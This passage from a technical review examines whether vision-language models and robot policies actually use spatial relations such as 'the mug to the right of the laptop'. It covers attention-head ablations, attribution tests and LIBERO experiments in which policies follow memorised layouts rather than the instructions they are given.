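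The last of them, choosing the object nearest to the landmark, can't occur in What'sUp, COCO-spatial or *Visual Spatial Reasoning*, because none of these has several objects of the target's category to choose from. It requires a scene like the earlier one with three mugs and a laptop.

| Shortcut | What the model does | Control that rules it out | Control that misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word prior | Prefers one relation word whatever the objects | Make each relation the right answer equally often and score opposite pairs together | Accuracy on photographs in which one relation is more common |
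| Object-pair prior | Gives the usual relation between the two named objects | Show the same objects in every arrangement, or pair one caption with a picture that fits it and one that doesn't | Balancing the relation words overall but not for each pair of objects |
| Absolute position | Reads which part of the picture the target is in and ignores the landmark | Keep the target still and move the landmark, or ask about every pair in a row of three | Left and right in What'sUp, where only the target moves |
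| Image perspective | Treats the higher object as the farther one | Vary height and depth separately, or score pictures in which the farther object is lower on their own | Mirroring the picture left to right, which leaves every height the same |
| Landmark proximity | Chooses the candidate nearest to the landmark | Put a distractor at the same distance on the landmark's other side and reverse the relation | Tests with only one object of the target's category |

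## Whether both kinds of expression use the same internal route

A model might find "the red mug" and "the mug to the right of the laptop" with the same internal components, or it might need extra steps involving the laptop for the second phrase. Comparing its answers can't settle this, so several teams have looked inside models for the components that connect a phrase to an image region. Most have studied attention heads.

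Attention heads are the only parts of a language model that move information between tokens. When a head updates a token, it gives a weight to every token up to that point, and the weights add up to 1. It then adds the weighted sum of those tokens' transformed vectors to the token's own vector. A head that gives most of its weight to the patches showing a mug therefore copies information from those patches to the token it is updating. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 28 layers of 28 heads, or 784 in all.

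### Three heads that outline the object

In *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied the attention weights from the last word of a phrase to the image patches. (They are not the team that found location codes on object words.) Averaged over all heads, these weights form a noisy map that reveals little. But a few heads, which the researchers call localisation heads, consistently attend to the object that the phrase describes.

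They identified these heads without using the true boxes. A head first had to give a large enough share of its weight to the image, at least 0.24 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Its weight also had to fall in one compact area. To measure this, the researchers kept the patches with above-average weight, grouped adjacent ones into clusters, and computed the spatial entropy

H = −Σ P(C) log P(C)

where P(C) is the share of the kept patches that belong to cluster C. One cluster gives H = 0, and two equal clusters give about 0.69. For each of 1,000 RefCOCO examples, they listed the ten qualifying heads with the lowest entropy, then ranked all heads by how often they appeared on these lists. Higher-ranked heads also overlapped more with the true objects.

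To get a box, the researchers smoothed and added the maps of the top three heads, kept the patches with high values and drew a rectangle around the largest area. With LLaVA-1.5-13B, this method found the target for 87.2 percent of expressions in the RefCOCO validation set. Shikra-13B, which builds on the same language model and was trained to write boxes, scored 87.8 percent.

Three heads are enough because each one outlines the object fairly well. In a version of the test that required exact outlines, the average score of ten models was 64.5 with one head, 67.1 with three and 58.9 with five. The second and third heads fill in parts that the first misses, while later ones add attention from elsewhere in the picture. Using the same three heads for every picture also matters. Choosing the three most suitable attention maps separately for each example lowered accuracy from 87.2 to 67.4 percent,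 since a compact patch of attention can lie on an object that the phrase doesn't mention.

By the last word, the model has processed the whole phrase, so a localisation head may reflect a selection already made in earlier layers. In the one failure that Kang, Kim and colleagues examine, the phrase is "third from right" in a picture of bananas, and the head attends to both the third and the fourth banana, which is the right category but leaves the order unresolved. The attention maps do not show where in the model this uncertainty arose, or whether the model uses these heads when it generates a bounding box itself.

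### Heads that models need for grounding

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, tested whether models need such heads by switching them off. They ranked heads by

score of a head = average over examples and output tokens of [total weight from the output token to the visual tokens inside the true box]

The output tokens are the ones the model generates as it writes the box. The researchers compared eight versions of the score, and the choice of tokens mattered most. In Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy on RefCOCO fell from 91.3 to 20.4 percent when they switched off the top 20 heads ranked by attention from output tokens. It fell only to 51.1 percent when they ranked the heads by attention from the words of the prompt.

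The researchers call the top-ranked heads visual retrieval heads. The table shows accuracy before and after they set the heads' output to zero. Twenty heads make up 2.6 percent of the total in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B and 1.7 percent in the other two models.

| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 86.2% → 7.5% | 91.3% → 20.4% | 93.6% → 8.8% | 90.5% → 32.1% |
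| RefCOCO+ | 78.5% → 7.5% | 84.2% → 17.0% | 86.8% → 8.0% | 83.4% → 25.4% |
| RefCOCOg | 82.8% → 9.2% | 87.7% → 23.5% | 90.0% → 12.1% | 86.8% → 32.1% |
| Toloka | 67.4% → 1.1% | 77.7% → 5.0% | 81.2% → 1.6% | 67.0% → 10.3% |
| RefSpatialBench | 43% → 0% | 47% → 6% | 39% → 6% | 44% → 5% |

Park and colleagues report a maximum loss of 80 points, but InternVL3-8B lost slightly more on RefCOCO. Switching off 20 random heads lowered scores by at most 1.6 points on the three RefCOCO datasets and by up to 10 points on RefSpatialBench, which has only 100 items. Without their retrieval heads, the models still wrote correctly formatted boxes but put them in the wrong place.

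The heads seem to come from the language model rather than from its combination with a vision encoder. Magma-8B and LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B are built on the same language model but have different vision encoders. Park and colleagues switched off, in each model, the heads they had found in the other. Accuracy fell from 68.8 to 0 percent in Magma and from 85.8 to 5.8 percent in LLaVA-NeXT.

They also report that heads found with RefCOCO matter for questions about attributes, spatial reasoning and counting. The evidence for spatial reasoning is limited, because they used only the single-object questions from Spatial457 and the object-size questions from SpatialRGPT, neither of which requires comparing two positions. The overall score on CV-Bench, which does include questions about relations, fell by 12 to 22 points, but the paper doesn't report a separate score for those questions.

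Another weakness is that Park and colleagues compared their heads with only one random set of 20, as Kadir and Sonntag (2026) point out in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* Kadir and Sonntag ran this kind of test on Qwen3-VL-8B with many random sets drawn from the same layers. They first tested heads found with requests such as "Find the truck". Blocking these heads' access to the image reduced the model's confidence in the right answer to a multiple-choice question far more than blocking any of 250 random sets did. But when they forced the heads to attend to a chosen part of the picture, the answer followed no more reliably than with random heads. The model therefore needs these heads, but they don't have special control over where it looks.

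### Whether the two kinds of expression share heads

RefCOCO+ has no location words and RefSpatialBench emphasises spatial relations, so they roughly represent direct and relational expressions. Park and colleagues publish the top 20 heads for each benchmark. The RefCOCO+ and RefSpatialBench lists share 15 heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 17 in Qwen3-VL-8B, 18 in InternVL3-8B and 17 in InternVL3.5-8B. Two random lists would share fewer than one on average. The lists for RefCOCO and RefCOCO+, which use the same photographs, share 18 to 20.

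The method almost guarantees this large overlap. It scores only the attention weight that a head gives to the target while the model writes the box. At that point, the model has to read the target's location from the image for either kind of expression. A head that attended to the laptop, or that passed the laptop's position to the word "right", would score zero. The method can therefore show that the two routes share a final step, but it would miss differences in earlier steps.

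*Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) reports this kind of division of labour in a related task, in which a model describes several objects in turn. One group of heads attends mostly to the words describing the previous object, which the model needs to work out which object comes next. Another group attends to the image patches of the object being described. A score based on attention to the target would find only the second group.

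Kadir and Sonntag's results also suggest that the routes differ in part. They searched for heads using either "Find the truck" or a question about what is happening in the Nth panel from the left of a strip of pictures. The two types of question shared a median of 55 of their top 100 heads, compared with 96 to 99 for the same question on two random halves of the data. Identifying something by its place in a row may therefore involve different heads from identifying it by name. However, the task also changed, from finding an object to describing a scene, and "the Nth panel from the left" has no landmark.

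Switching off fewer heads also gives a weak hint that relational expressions might depend more heavily on the strongest heads. With only the top five heads off, Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 8 percent of its original accuracy on RefCOCO and 72 percent on RefSpatialBench. The share lost was also larger on RefSpatialBench in Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, but smaller in InternVL3-8B. Harder items of any kind might also fail sooner, since all four models lost a larger share of their accuracy on Toloka, which contains many kinds of expressions, than on RefCOCO.

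### How the object's tokens determine the box

After a model has chosen an object, it still has to determine the edges of the box. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) studied this step with COCO photographs that contained only one object of the category in the prompt. They changed the visual tokens at the language model's input and measured the share of correct boxes, averaged over three overlap thresholds.

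| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 35.3% | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| Object's tokens replaced by an average vector | 5.9% | 7.4% | 11.3% |
| Object's tokens shuffled among themselves | 35.3% | 45.2% | 37.7% |
| All tokens shuffled | 1.9% | 0.3% | 4.7% |

Replacing a similar number of random tokens had little effect, so the information the model needs lies mostly within the object's outline. In another test, the researchers copied randomly chosen tokens of the object into the ring of patches around it, so a face might have eyes below the mouth. The predicted boxes grew to match the enlarged area.

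Schaumlöffel and colleagues conclude that the extent of the object's tokens determines the box, while their arrangement within that extent is largely irrelevant. The third row supports this for the two LLaVA models. In InternVL3.5, shuffling the tokens reduced accuracy by almost half, so the conclusion holds less well for the most capable of the three models.

For a relational expression, this means the landmark matters for choosing the object but has no obvious part in drawing the box. That fits the finding on InstanceBench that when models get relational expressions wrong, they mostly choose the wrong object rather than outline the right one badly.

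The researchers also found signs that models identify an object before they locate it. They ran each model on a photograph with the object and on a copy with the object removed, then patched the output of one head at a time from the first run into the second. They compared the ten heads that did most to restore the correct box with the ten that did most to restore recognition of the object, and only one or two heads were in both groups. Yet switching off the recognition heads also made the boxes much less accurate. These results cover naming and locating a single object, and Schaumlöffel and colleagues leave relational grounding to future work.

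### Landmark first, target second?

A model could resolve "the mug to the right of the laptop" by finding the laptop, moving to its right and looking for a mug there. That route fails when there are several possible landmarks, as in Dale and Haddock's room with two tables. The model could instead compare all candidates for both objects at once, as the pair-scoring model did.

*Grounding Isn't Knowing*, by Liu, Li and colleagues, provides the most detailed evidence about the order of steps. It showed that Qwen2.5-VL-7B can still name a relation after losing the ability to draw a box around the target or the landmark. When the researchers replaced the landmark's tokens with an average vector, correct boxes for it fell from 86.6 to 25.6 percent, while accuracy on the relation stayed at 95.8 percent. Extending the replacement by one ring of patches lowered relation accuracy to 92.8 percent when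 applied to the landmark and 89.7 percent when applied to the target. Naming a relation thus requires the rough location of both objects but not their exact edges, and some of the location information lies in the surrounding patches.

Liu, Li and colleagues then tested at which layers the information appears. A probe could read the grid position of image patches best around layer 10. To find where the answer appears, they used the logit lens, which converts the last token's vector at each layer directly into a prediction. The accuracy of these predictions was near chance until about layer 19 and then rose to about 97 percent. The researchers describe a staged process in which the model establishes rough positions for the target and landmark, then turns them into a relation.

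Their evidence supports the second stage better than the first. The probe read the position of every patch in the picture, whatever the patch showed, so it reveals when the model has a map of the image but not when it has found the laptop on that map. But blocking all attention to the objects' tokens sharply reduced accuracy on the relation, which shows that the model uses the objects themselves.

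The box and relation tasks also rely on largely different heads. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the ten most important heads for each task had two in common. However, switching off the heads for boxes lowered accuracy on relations too. Liu, Li and colleagues infer that the two tasks share their early processing and then separate. The two LLaVA models add little evidence, because LLaVA-1.5-7B named the relation at chance level (24.8 percent with four options) and the 13B version reached only 40.2 percent.

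These questions name two objects and ask for the relation between them, so the experiment doesn't show which object a model finds first when it has to find a target.

*Reaching Is Not Finding* (2026) comes closer, with a model that helps a drone find its target. The model receives images with landmarks outlined in yellow from a map, and draws a box around the target described in an instruction. When the outlines alone were shifted by 40 metres, the box moved with them, and the success rate fell from 51.3 to 34.2 percent. In the model's middle layers, 27 percent of the attention from a landmark's name to the image falls inside that landmark's outline. The paper summarises the order of attention as landmark first, then target.

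This is direct evidence that a model can use the position of a landmark to choose a target. But the researchers had trained it for that task, and it did not have to find the landmarks because they were already outlined. Without this training, telling the model that the outlines marked references and not the target did not produce the same behaviour. The fine-tuned model still succeeded in a third of cases when the outlines were in the wrong place, which suggests that it also had other ways of finding the target.

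### A shared mark on the chosen object

*Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, by Song, Lepori and Pavlick, comes closest to comparing direct and relational reference inside a model. They put the question before the image so that the representations of the visual tokens could depend on it. Some questions identified objects by their own features, such as "How many shapes are red in the image?" Others identified objects by their position relative to a landmark, such as "What shapes are above the green square?"

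For each type of question, the average difference between an object's vectors when the question refers to it and when it doesn't gives a direction that marks an object as the one in question. Adding this direction to a blue cross's vectors made Qwen2.5-VL-7B count two green shapes where there was one. In the relational task, adding it to the object on the wrong side of the landmark and subtracting it from the correct one nearly always switched the answer. Random directions of the same size were consistently less effective.

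The researchers then tested the direction from one type of question on another. It usually worked, including from questions about features to questions about relations, except that the direction from relational questions did not transfer to counting. Qwen2.5-VL-7B therefore seems to mark an object as relevant in much the same way whether the question describes the object itself or its position relative to something else. In the relational task, the object's colour and shape became stronger in its vectors several layers after the mark appeared, so the model apparently selects the object first and retrieves its features afterwards.

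The shared mark is weak evidence of how the model chose the object. Song, Lepori and Pavlick left the landmark out when they trained their probes, so they could not tell whether it received its own mark, or received one earlier than the target did. In their test on photographs, the landmark was always the middle of three objects, so a model could answer by treating "left" as "leftmost", as it could with the rows of three squares that Cui, Prakash and colleagues used to study location codes. The answers were also words rather than bounding boxes, and models usually receive the picture before the question.

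### Whether the evidence lies in the right direction

If a model compares two positions, we might expect the parts of the picture that influence its answer to lie in the direction the question asks about. Attribution methods estimate how much each visual token contributed to an answer, and usually display the result as a heat map. *CREG* (Tan, Feng and Du, 2026) turns each map into a compass with eight sectors centred on the landmark. It adds up the contributions in each sector, giving less weight to distant patches, and measures the angle between the strongest sector and the true direction of the target. A random map is off by about 90 degrees on average.

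The table shows the average error for Qwen2-VL-7B on three sets of 240 to 300 questions about left, right, above and below.

| | Visual Spatial Reasoning | COCO-Pairs | VG-Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weight placed inside the target's true box | 32.7° | 15.0° | 14.2° |
| Best attribution method | 61.1° | 49.4° | 47.1° |
| Random weights | 89.9° | 94.2° | 91.4° |

The attribution maps do better than chance but are 28 to 34 degrees worse than a control that marks the target. The control has an advantage because it is given the target's location and the score measures the target's direction. A model that gave weight only to the target would do as well as the control without comparing anything, so a small error would not prove that a model uses the relation.

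Three further tests indicate that the maps reflect the layout of the picture more than the relation in the question. First, Tan and colleagues kept the picture and traced the contributions to a different answer, for example "right" instead of "left". The compass barely changed, and it matched the new direction 24.9 percent of the time (chance is 25 percent). Second, placing the compass's centre at a random point gave errors no larger than placing it at the landmark. Third, when they moved the landmark but not the target, changes in direction explained 1.3 percent of the variation in the compass, and changes in location explained 6.9 percent.

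Tan and colleagues present these as findings about attribution methods, not about what models represent. That caution is justified, because the patching experiments of Salazar and colleagues and of Song, Paperno and Gatt locate much of the comparison between objects in the words of the question, where a heat map over image patches could miss it. In CREG, extra training also improved a model's answers without reliably improving the compass. So whether a heat map plausibly highlights the right object is poor evidence of whether the model followed the relation.

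### The comparison that no study has made

None of these studies of attention heads reports separate results for direct and relational expressions. Kang, Kim and colleagues pool all the expressions in each RefCOCO dataset, and Schaumlöffel and colleagues use only object names. Park and colleagues include a benchmark that emphasises relations, but its items show different objects from those in the other benchmarks, and they do not test whether heads found with direct expressions account for the results on relational ones.

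The heads may still do only what a direct expression requires, which is to find the patches that match a description and pass on their location. Another part of the model would then have to work out which mug is to the right of the laptop, or the model might skip that step and choose the most conspicuous mug. Switching off the heads would ruin the answer in either case.

Testing whether direct and relational expressions use the same internal route would require two expressions for the same target in the same picture, as in InstanceBench, and a score that counts attention to the landmark as well as the target. If relational expressions have a separate route, switching off some attention heads should move the box for "the mug to the right of the laptop" to another mug but leave the box for "the mug with the chipped rim" in place. If switching off any set of heads impairs both kinds equally,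 either the model's comparison of the mug's position with the laptop's is spread too widely across the model to isolate, or the model never makes that comparison.

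## Whether robots act on the relation or on a remembered layout

Developers build vision-language-action models, also called policies, by training a vision-language model further on recorded demonstrations until it turns camera images and an instruction into movements of a robot arm. π0.5, a policy from Physical Intelligence, predicts ten short movements at a time, carries out five and then predicts again from new images. Where the arm goes shows which object the policy has selected, so robot experiments offer another test of whether a model uses a relation.

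### Two identical bowls

The obvious benchmark for testing whether robots act on the relation is LIBERO-Spatial, one of several sets of simulated tabletop tasks introduced in *LIBERO* (2023). In each of its ten tasks, the robot has to put a black bowl on a plate, and the scene contains two identical black bowls in different positions. Nine of the instructions, which are listed in *SPA* (2024), name a landmark, as in "the black bowl between the plate and the ramekin", and the tenth specifies the bowl at the centre of the table. Since "black bowl" describes both bowls, a person would need the rest of the phrase to choose the right one.

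A trained policy may not act on the relation, because it has seen each layout before. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, point out that the ten tasks share one goal and differ only in how the objects are arranged at the start. The test repeats the tasks from the training demonstrations, so a policy can recognise the arrangement and repeat the movement that went with it. This is the co-occurrence shortcut applied to whole layouts instead of pairs of objects.

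Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, describe the problem with Bayes' rule:

P(action | picture, instruction) ∝ P(action | picture) × P(instruction | action, picture)

As with the mug under the table, a strong expectation can outweigh the evidence. Here the expectation comes from the picture (the first factor) and the evidence comes from the instruction (the second). If every demonstration in a given layout ended at the same bowl, the first factor is close to zero for the other bowl.

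### Taking the instruction away

Xie and Alanwar replaced the instructions with gibberish or an empty string. OpenVLA-OFT, a policy built on the open model OpenVLA, still succeeded in 61 to 64 percent of its attempts on LIBERO-Spatial. Choosing a bowl at random would give at most about 50 percent, so the score alone isn't far above guessing. But success was all or nothing across tasks, which random choice would not produce, so the policy apparently went for the same bowl each time in a given layout. A version trained on all the LIBERO sets together still succeeded in 82 to 86 percent of attempts, and π0.5 in 76 to 79 percent.

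Some layouts may be so similar that a policy can't tell from the image which bowl is meant. *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes* (2026) describes two LIBERO-Spatial tasks set in the same scene, where only the instruction identifies which of two bowls to take. A policy given no readable instruction would always take the same bowl, passing one task and failing the other. When the researchers switched the instruction from one bowl to the other partway through a run, π0.5 continued as before. The new instruction still reached the part of the model that generates movements, but the arm's situation had already determined what it would do.

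Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, damaged the instructions in several ways. The table shows success on LIBERO-Spatial.

| Instruction | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.8% | 95.4% |
| Words in random order | 83.0% | 96.4% |
| Each word masked with probability 0.4 | 15.2% | 87.2% |
| Each word masked with probability 0.8 | 0.8% | 60.0% |
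| "Do something" | 29.2% | 47.8% |
| Empty | 29.8% | 65.0% |

π0, the predecessor of π0.5, falls to 29.2 percent when told only "do something". That looks like a policy that depends on the relation, but the masked instructions suggest otherwise. With most words masked, π0 succeeded less than 1 percent of the time, far below its score with no words at all. If it had merely lost track of which bowl to take, it should still have put the right one on the plate fairly often. Unfamiliar text seems to disrupt its movements altogether, so a large drop after removing the instruction doesn't show that the policy was using what the instruction said.

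Shuffling the words in the instructions is no better as a test of whether a policy uses the relation. Each of the ten instructions has a different combination of words, counting repeats, so a policy can identify a memorised task from the words alone, in any order. π0.5 performed no worse when the order changed.

### New instructions in familiar scenes

In a stricter test, Fang and colleagues kept the layouts of LIBERO-Spatial scenes but wrote 15 new instructions targeting objects that had only been background in training. They recorded whether the gripper touched the requested object and whether the robot completed the scene's old task instead.

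| | Usual instruction: success | No instruction: success | New instruction: touched the requested object | New instruction: completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6% | 83.2% | 6.8% | 80.7% |
| π0 | 96.8% | 28.0% | 70.9% | 19.1% |
| π0.5 | 98.8% | 68.2% | 39.3% | 56.9% |

All three policies look equally good on the standard test, but at least in this small group, the better a policy did without an instruction, the less it followed a new one. Removing the old task's object from the scene raised the average rate of touching the requested object from 39.0 to 64.4 percent and doubled the success rate from 20 to 40 percent. The policies could follow many of the new instructions, but the familiar object interfered when it was present.

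Policies show the same weakness with direct expressions. In LIBERO-Object, the instructions are direct ("pick up the ketchup"), but each target comes with its own set of surrounding objects. When Xie and Alanwar gave OpenVLA-OFT the instruction for a different task that was possible in the same scene, it completed the requested task in 0 to 1 percent of episodes. In LIBERO-Goal, where one scene serves ten different goals, the same kind of policy completed the requested task in 97 percent of episodes. The policies used the instruction only when they had needed it during training to tell tasks apart.

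π0.5 behaved differently on LIBERO-Object. It completed the requested task in 28 percent of the swapped episodes, the scene's usual task in 30 percent, and neither in 42 percent. It had kept some use of the instruction, but not enough to overrule the layout reliably.

### Moving the target

Another test keeps the instruction correct but moves the object. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, moved a bowl, a wine bottle and a packet of cream cheese from their training positions. They counted a reach when the gripper first closed on the requested object.

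| | Success on the standard LIBERO tasks | Reach, moved less than 20 cm | Reach, moved 20–30 cm | Reach, moved more than 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.8% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 87.3% | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |
| TurboVLA | 97.7% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 0% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 80.0% | 50.0% | 3.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.7% | 100% | 55.0% | 24.0% |

When the object was moved more than 30 cm, five of the six policies almost never reached it, and most of them went to its old place. In a related test on five LIBERO-Object tasks, the researchers swapped the requested object with another, and the same five policies closed the gripper at the old location in 796 of 800 episodes.

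To find out what the policies had memorised, Zhang and colleagues kept a scene fixed and asked for a different object in it. OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA always went to the target location from the scene's original task, and SmolVLA did so in 167 of 200 episodes. For these three, the layout determined the destination. π0 responded to the new name, but in 197 of 200 episodes it went to where the newly named object had stood in training, although the object was now elsewhere. A test that only checks whether a changed instruction changes the movement would suggest that π0 understood the instruction, when it had learned to associate the name with a place.

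Policies appear to hold up better on LIBERO-Spatial when objects move. The six policies still reached the target in 71 to 90 percent of trials, but their success rates fell to between 0 and 45 percent. SmolVLA reached the target 88.8 percent of the time but never finished the task. The change evidently disrupted something after the grasp, so the high reach rates are weak evidence that the relation guided the arm. Several policies had a reach rate of exactly 90.0 percent, as they would if the change left nine of the ten targets easy to reach and one out of reach.

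### Two routes from the words to the arm

π0.5 is the most informative case, because its internal vectors suggest that it does locate the moved object. Attention from the object's name to the image patches showing the object was 6.4 times the image average in π0.5, against 0.8 times in π0. Unlike most of the models discussed earlier, π0.5 lets its image tokens read the instruction. The instruction can therefore influence the movement by marking the object in the image tokens, or by going straight to the tokens that generate movements.

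Zhang and colleagues tested π0.5 in 200 episodes with exchanged objects, blocking one route at a time. With neither route blocked, π0.5 reached the moved target 29 times. It never did when they blocked the instruction from reaching the image tokens, but it succeeded 64 times when they blocked the direct route instead. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and π0.5 reached the target in 199 of 200 episodes. The direct route carries the target's remembered location, which matches its real location when the objects have not been moved.

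The team then strengthened one route and cancelled the other at every step:

adjusted movement = v + 5 × (v − v without the image route) − (v − v without the direct route)

Here v is the movement that the model predicts, and the two bracketed differences estimate what each route contributes. For the image route, the researchers blocked only the main camera's tokens from attending to the object names. Without retraining, reach in the exchanged LIBERO-Object scenes rose from 22.0 to 52.6 percent, and task success rose from 16.6 to 40.8 percent, so π0.5 could already find and grasp many of the objects it had been missing. However, the targets were named directly ("the butter"), so the experiment doesn't establish that the image route can also carry a relation.

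### Starting from the target or from the landmark

A relation can also specify where to put something. *Same Goal, Different Words* (Abbas, Seraj and colleagues, 2026) tested three world-action models, which predict future camera images as well as movements. The robot had to place one object relative to another, and the researchers worded each goal in several ways. The target-first version asked it to move the mustard bottle so that "the mustard bottle is to the right of the raisin box". The landmark-first version asked it to move the same bottle so that "the raisin box is to the left of the mustard bottle". Each pair of runs started from identical positions.

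For this goal, the robot succeeded in 20 of 24 runs with the target-first wording and 2 of 24 with the landmark-first wording. The bottle started to the left of the box, so if the policy applied the sentence's "left" to the bottle, the instruction would already be satisfied. This would be the role reversal described earlier, affecting the robot's actions. But the landmark-first wording changes both the order of the objects and the relation word, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

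Over all 12 goals, the target-first wording did better than the landmark-first wording by 12.2 percentage points (95 percent interval 8.6 to 15.4), but the gap varied widely between goals. Placing a cube behind a bowl worked better with the landmark-first wording, and across the four cube goals the differences cancelled out. If policies simply attached the relation word to the wrong object, the same gap should have appeared for every direction.

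The scoring adds some noise. It checked only the final arrangement, not which object had moved, and in one run the robot got the cube behind the bowl by moving the bowl. Three of the goals were already true before the robot moved.

Abbas and colleagues also tested the language models inside the policies on ten of the goals, using text alone. The language model in the policy FLUX 3 Action interpreted all ten target-first instructions correctly but only four of the landmark-first ones, and it reversed the relation in all six errors. Cosmos3 Nano's language model got all ten right in both forms, yet the robot policy built on it still did better with target-first wording. FLUX may therefore be misreading the sentence itself, while Nano's errors probably arise later, when the model combines the sentence with the scene or turns it into movement.

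### Landmarks along a route

Landmarks matter even more in navigation, where an instruction may tell a robot to turn left at the piano. For *Do Navigation VLA Models Ground What They Are Told?*, Sun, Xing and colleagues (2026) collected 7,228 moments from simulated routes, each with an instruction and an outline of a landmark visible in the current view. They tested eight navigation models in two ways.

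The first test used attribution methods to check whether the most influential image regions fell on the landmark, and whether they did so more often when the model's next movement was acceptable. Across 60 combinations of model, method and time span, the difference ranged from −4.9 to +4.6 percentage points. Only two combinations, both from the model StreamVLN, showed a statistically supported positive link.

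They then painted over the landmark with the average colour of the rest of the image, and in a separate run painted over a patch of the same shape elsewhere. Painting over the whole image changed the output in all 23 configurations, so the models were using their cameras. Only six configurations showed a larger average change in output when the landmark was hidden than when the other patch was hidden.

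This is limited evidence that models ignore the landmark, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a null result doesn't prove it. The painted patch keeps the landmark's outline, and the control patch may cover a doorway that matters just as much for steering. Many instructions also make the landmark unnecessary for the next step. "Turn slight left and move towards the black chair" gives the direction, so a model can make the correct movement without finding the chair, much as a policy can pick up the correct bowl without using the phrase "next to the ramekin".

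### What carries over to models that output boxes

Memorising layouts can help robot policies far more than it can help grounding models. LIBERO-Spatial has only ten instructions, each tied to a starting layout. Grounding datasets are far larger and often contain expressions for several objects in the same picture, so remembering the picture is not enough to identify the target. Without a useful phrase, Qwen2.5-VL-72B found only about a third of RefCOCO targets, while OpenVLA-OFT completed 83.2 percent of LIBERO-Spatial tasks with no instruction. This gap somewhat overstates the difference in memorisation, because the robot usually has only two bowls to choose between.

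Robot training can also weaken abilities the underlying model had. π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 all start from PaliGemma, a vision-language model from Google. Zhang and colleagues found that in PaliGemma, the attention from an object's name follows the object when it moves. After robot training, but before any training on LIBERO, this was still true of π0.5 but not of π0 or π0-FAST. So when π0 goes to the wrong place, PaliGemma wouldn't necessarily draw the box there.

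Redundant instructions are only part of the explanation. Xie and Alanwar painted a coloured square in the corner of every training image for LIBERO-Goal, with a different colour for each task, so that the square alone identified the task. The policy never learned to use it. When the square and the instruction conflicted, the policy followed the instruction in 92 percent of episodes, against 93 percent for a policy trained without squares. Xie and Alanwar attribute this to the model already being able to identify the task from the words, so that a second cue could not reduce its errors further. A layout, unlike a coloured square, may override the instruction because the vision encoder represents object arrangements before robot training starts.

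The language tests by Abbas and colleagues apply most directly to vision-language models because they involved no robot training. A model that reads "the raisin box is to the left of the mustard bottle" as a request to put the bottle on the left could make the same mistake when it has to draw a bounding box.

To find where a failure with the bowls starts, one could move both bowls to places absent from the demonstrations, ask the underlying vision-language model to draw a box around "the black bowl next to the ramekin", and compare the box with the bowl the arm reaches for. If the box is correct but the arm reaches for the wrong bowl, the fault would be in the action training, and if the box is wrong, at least part of the fault would be in the vision-language model.
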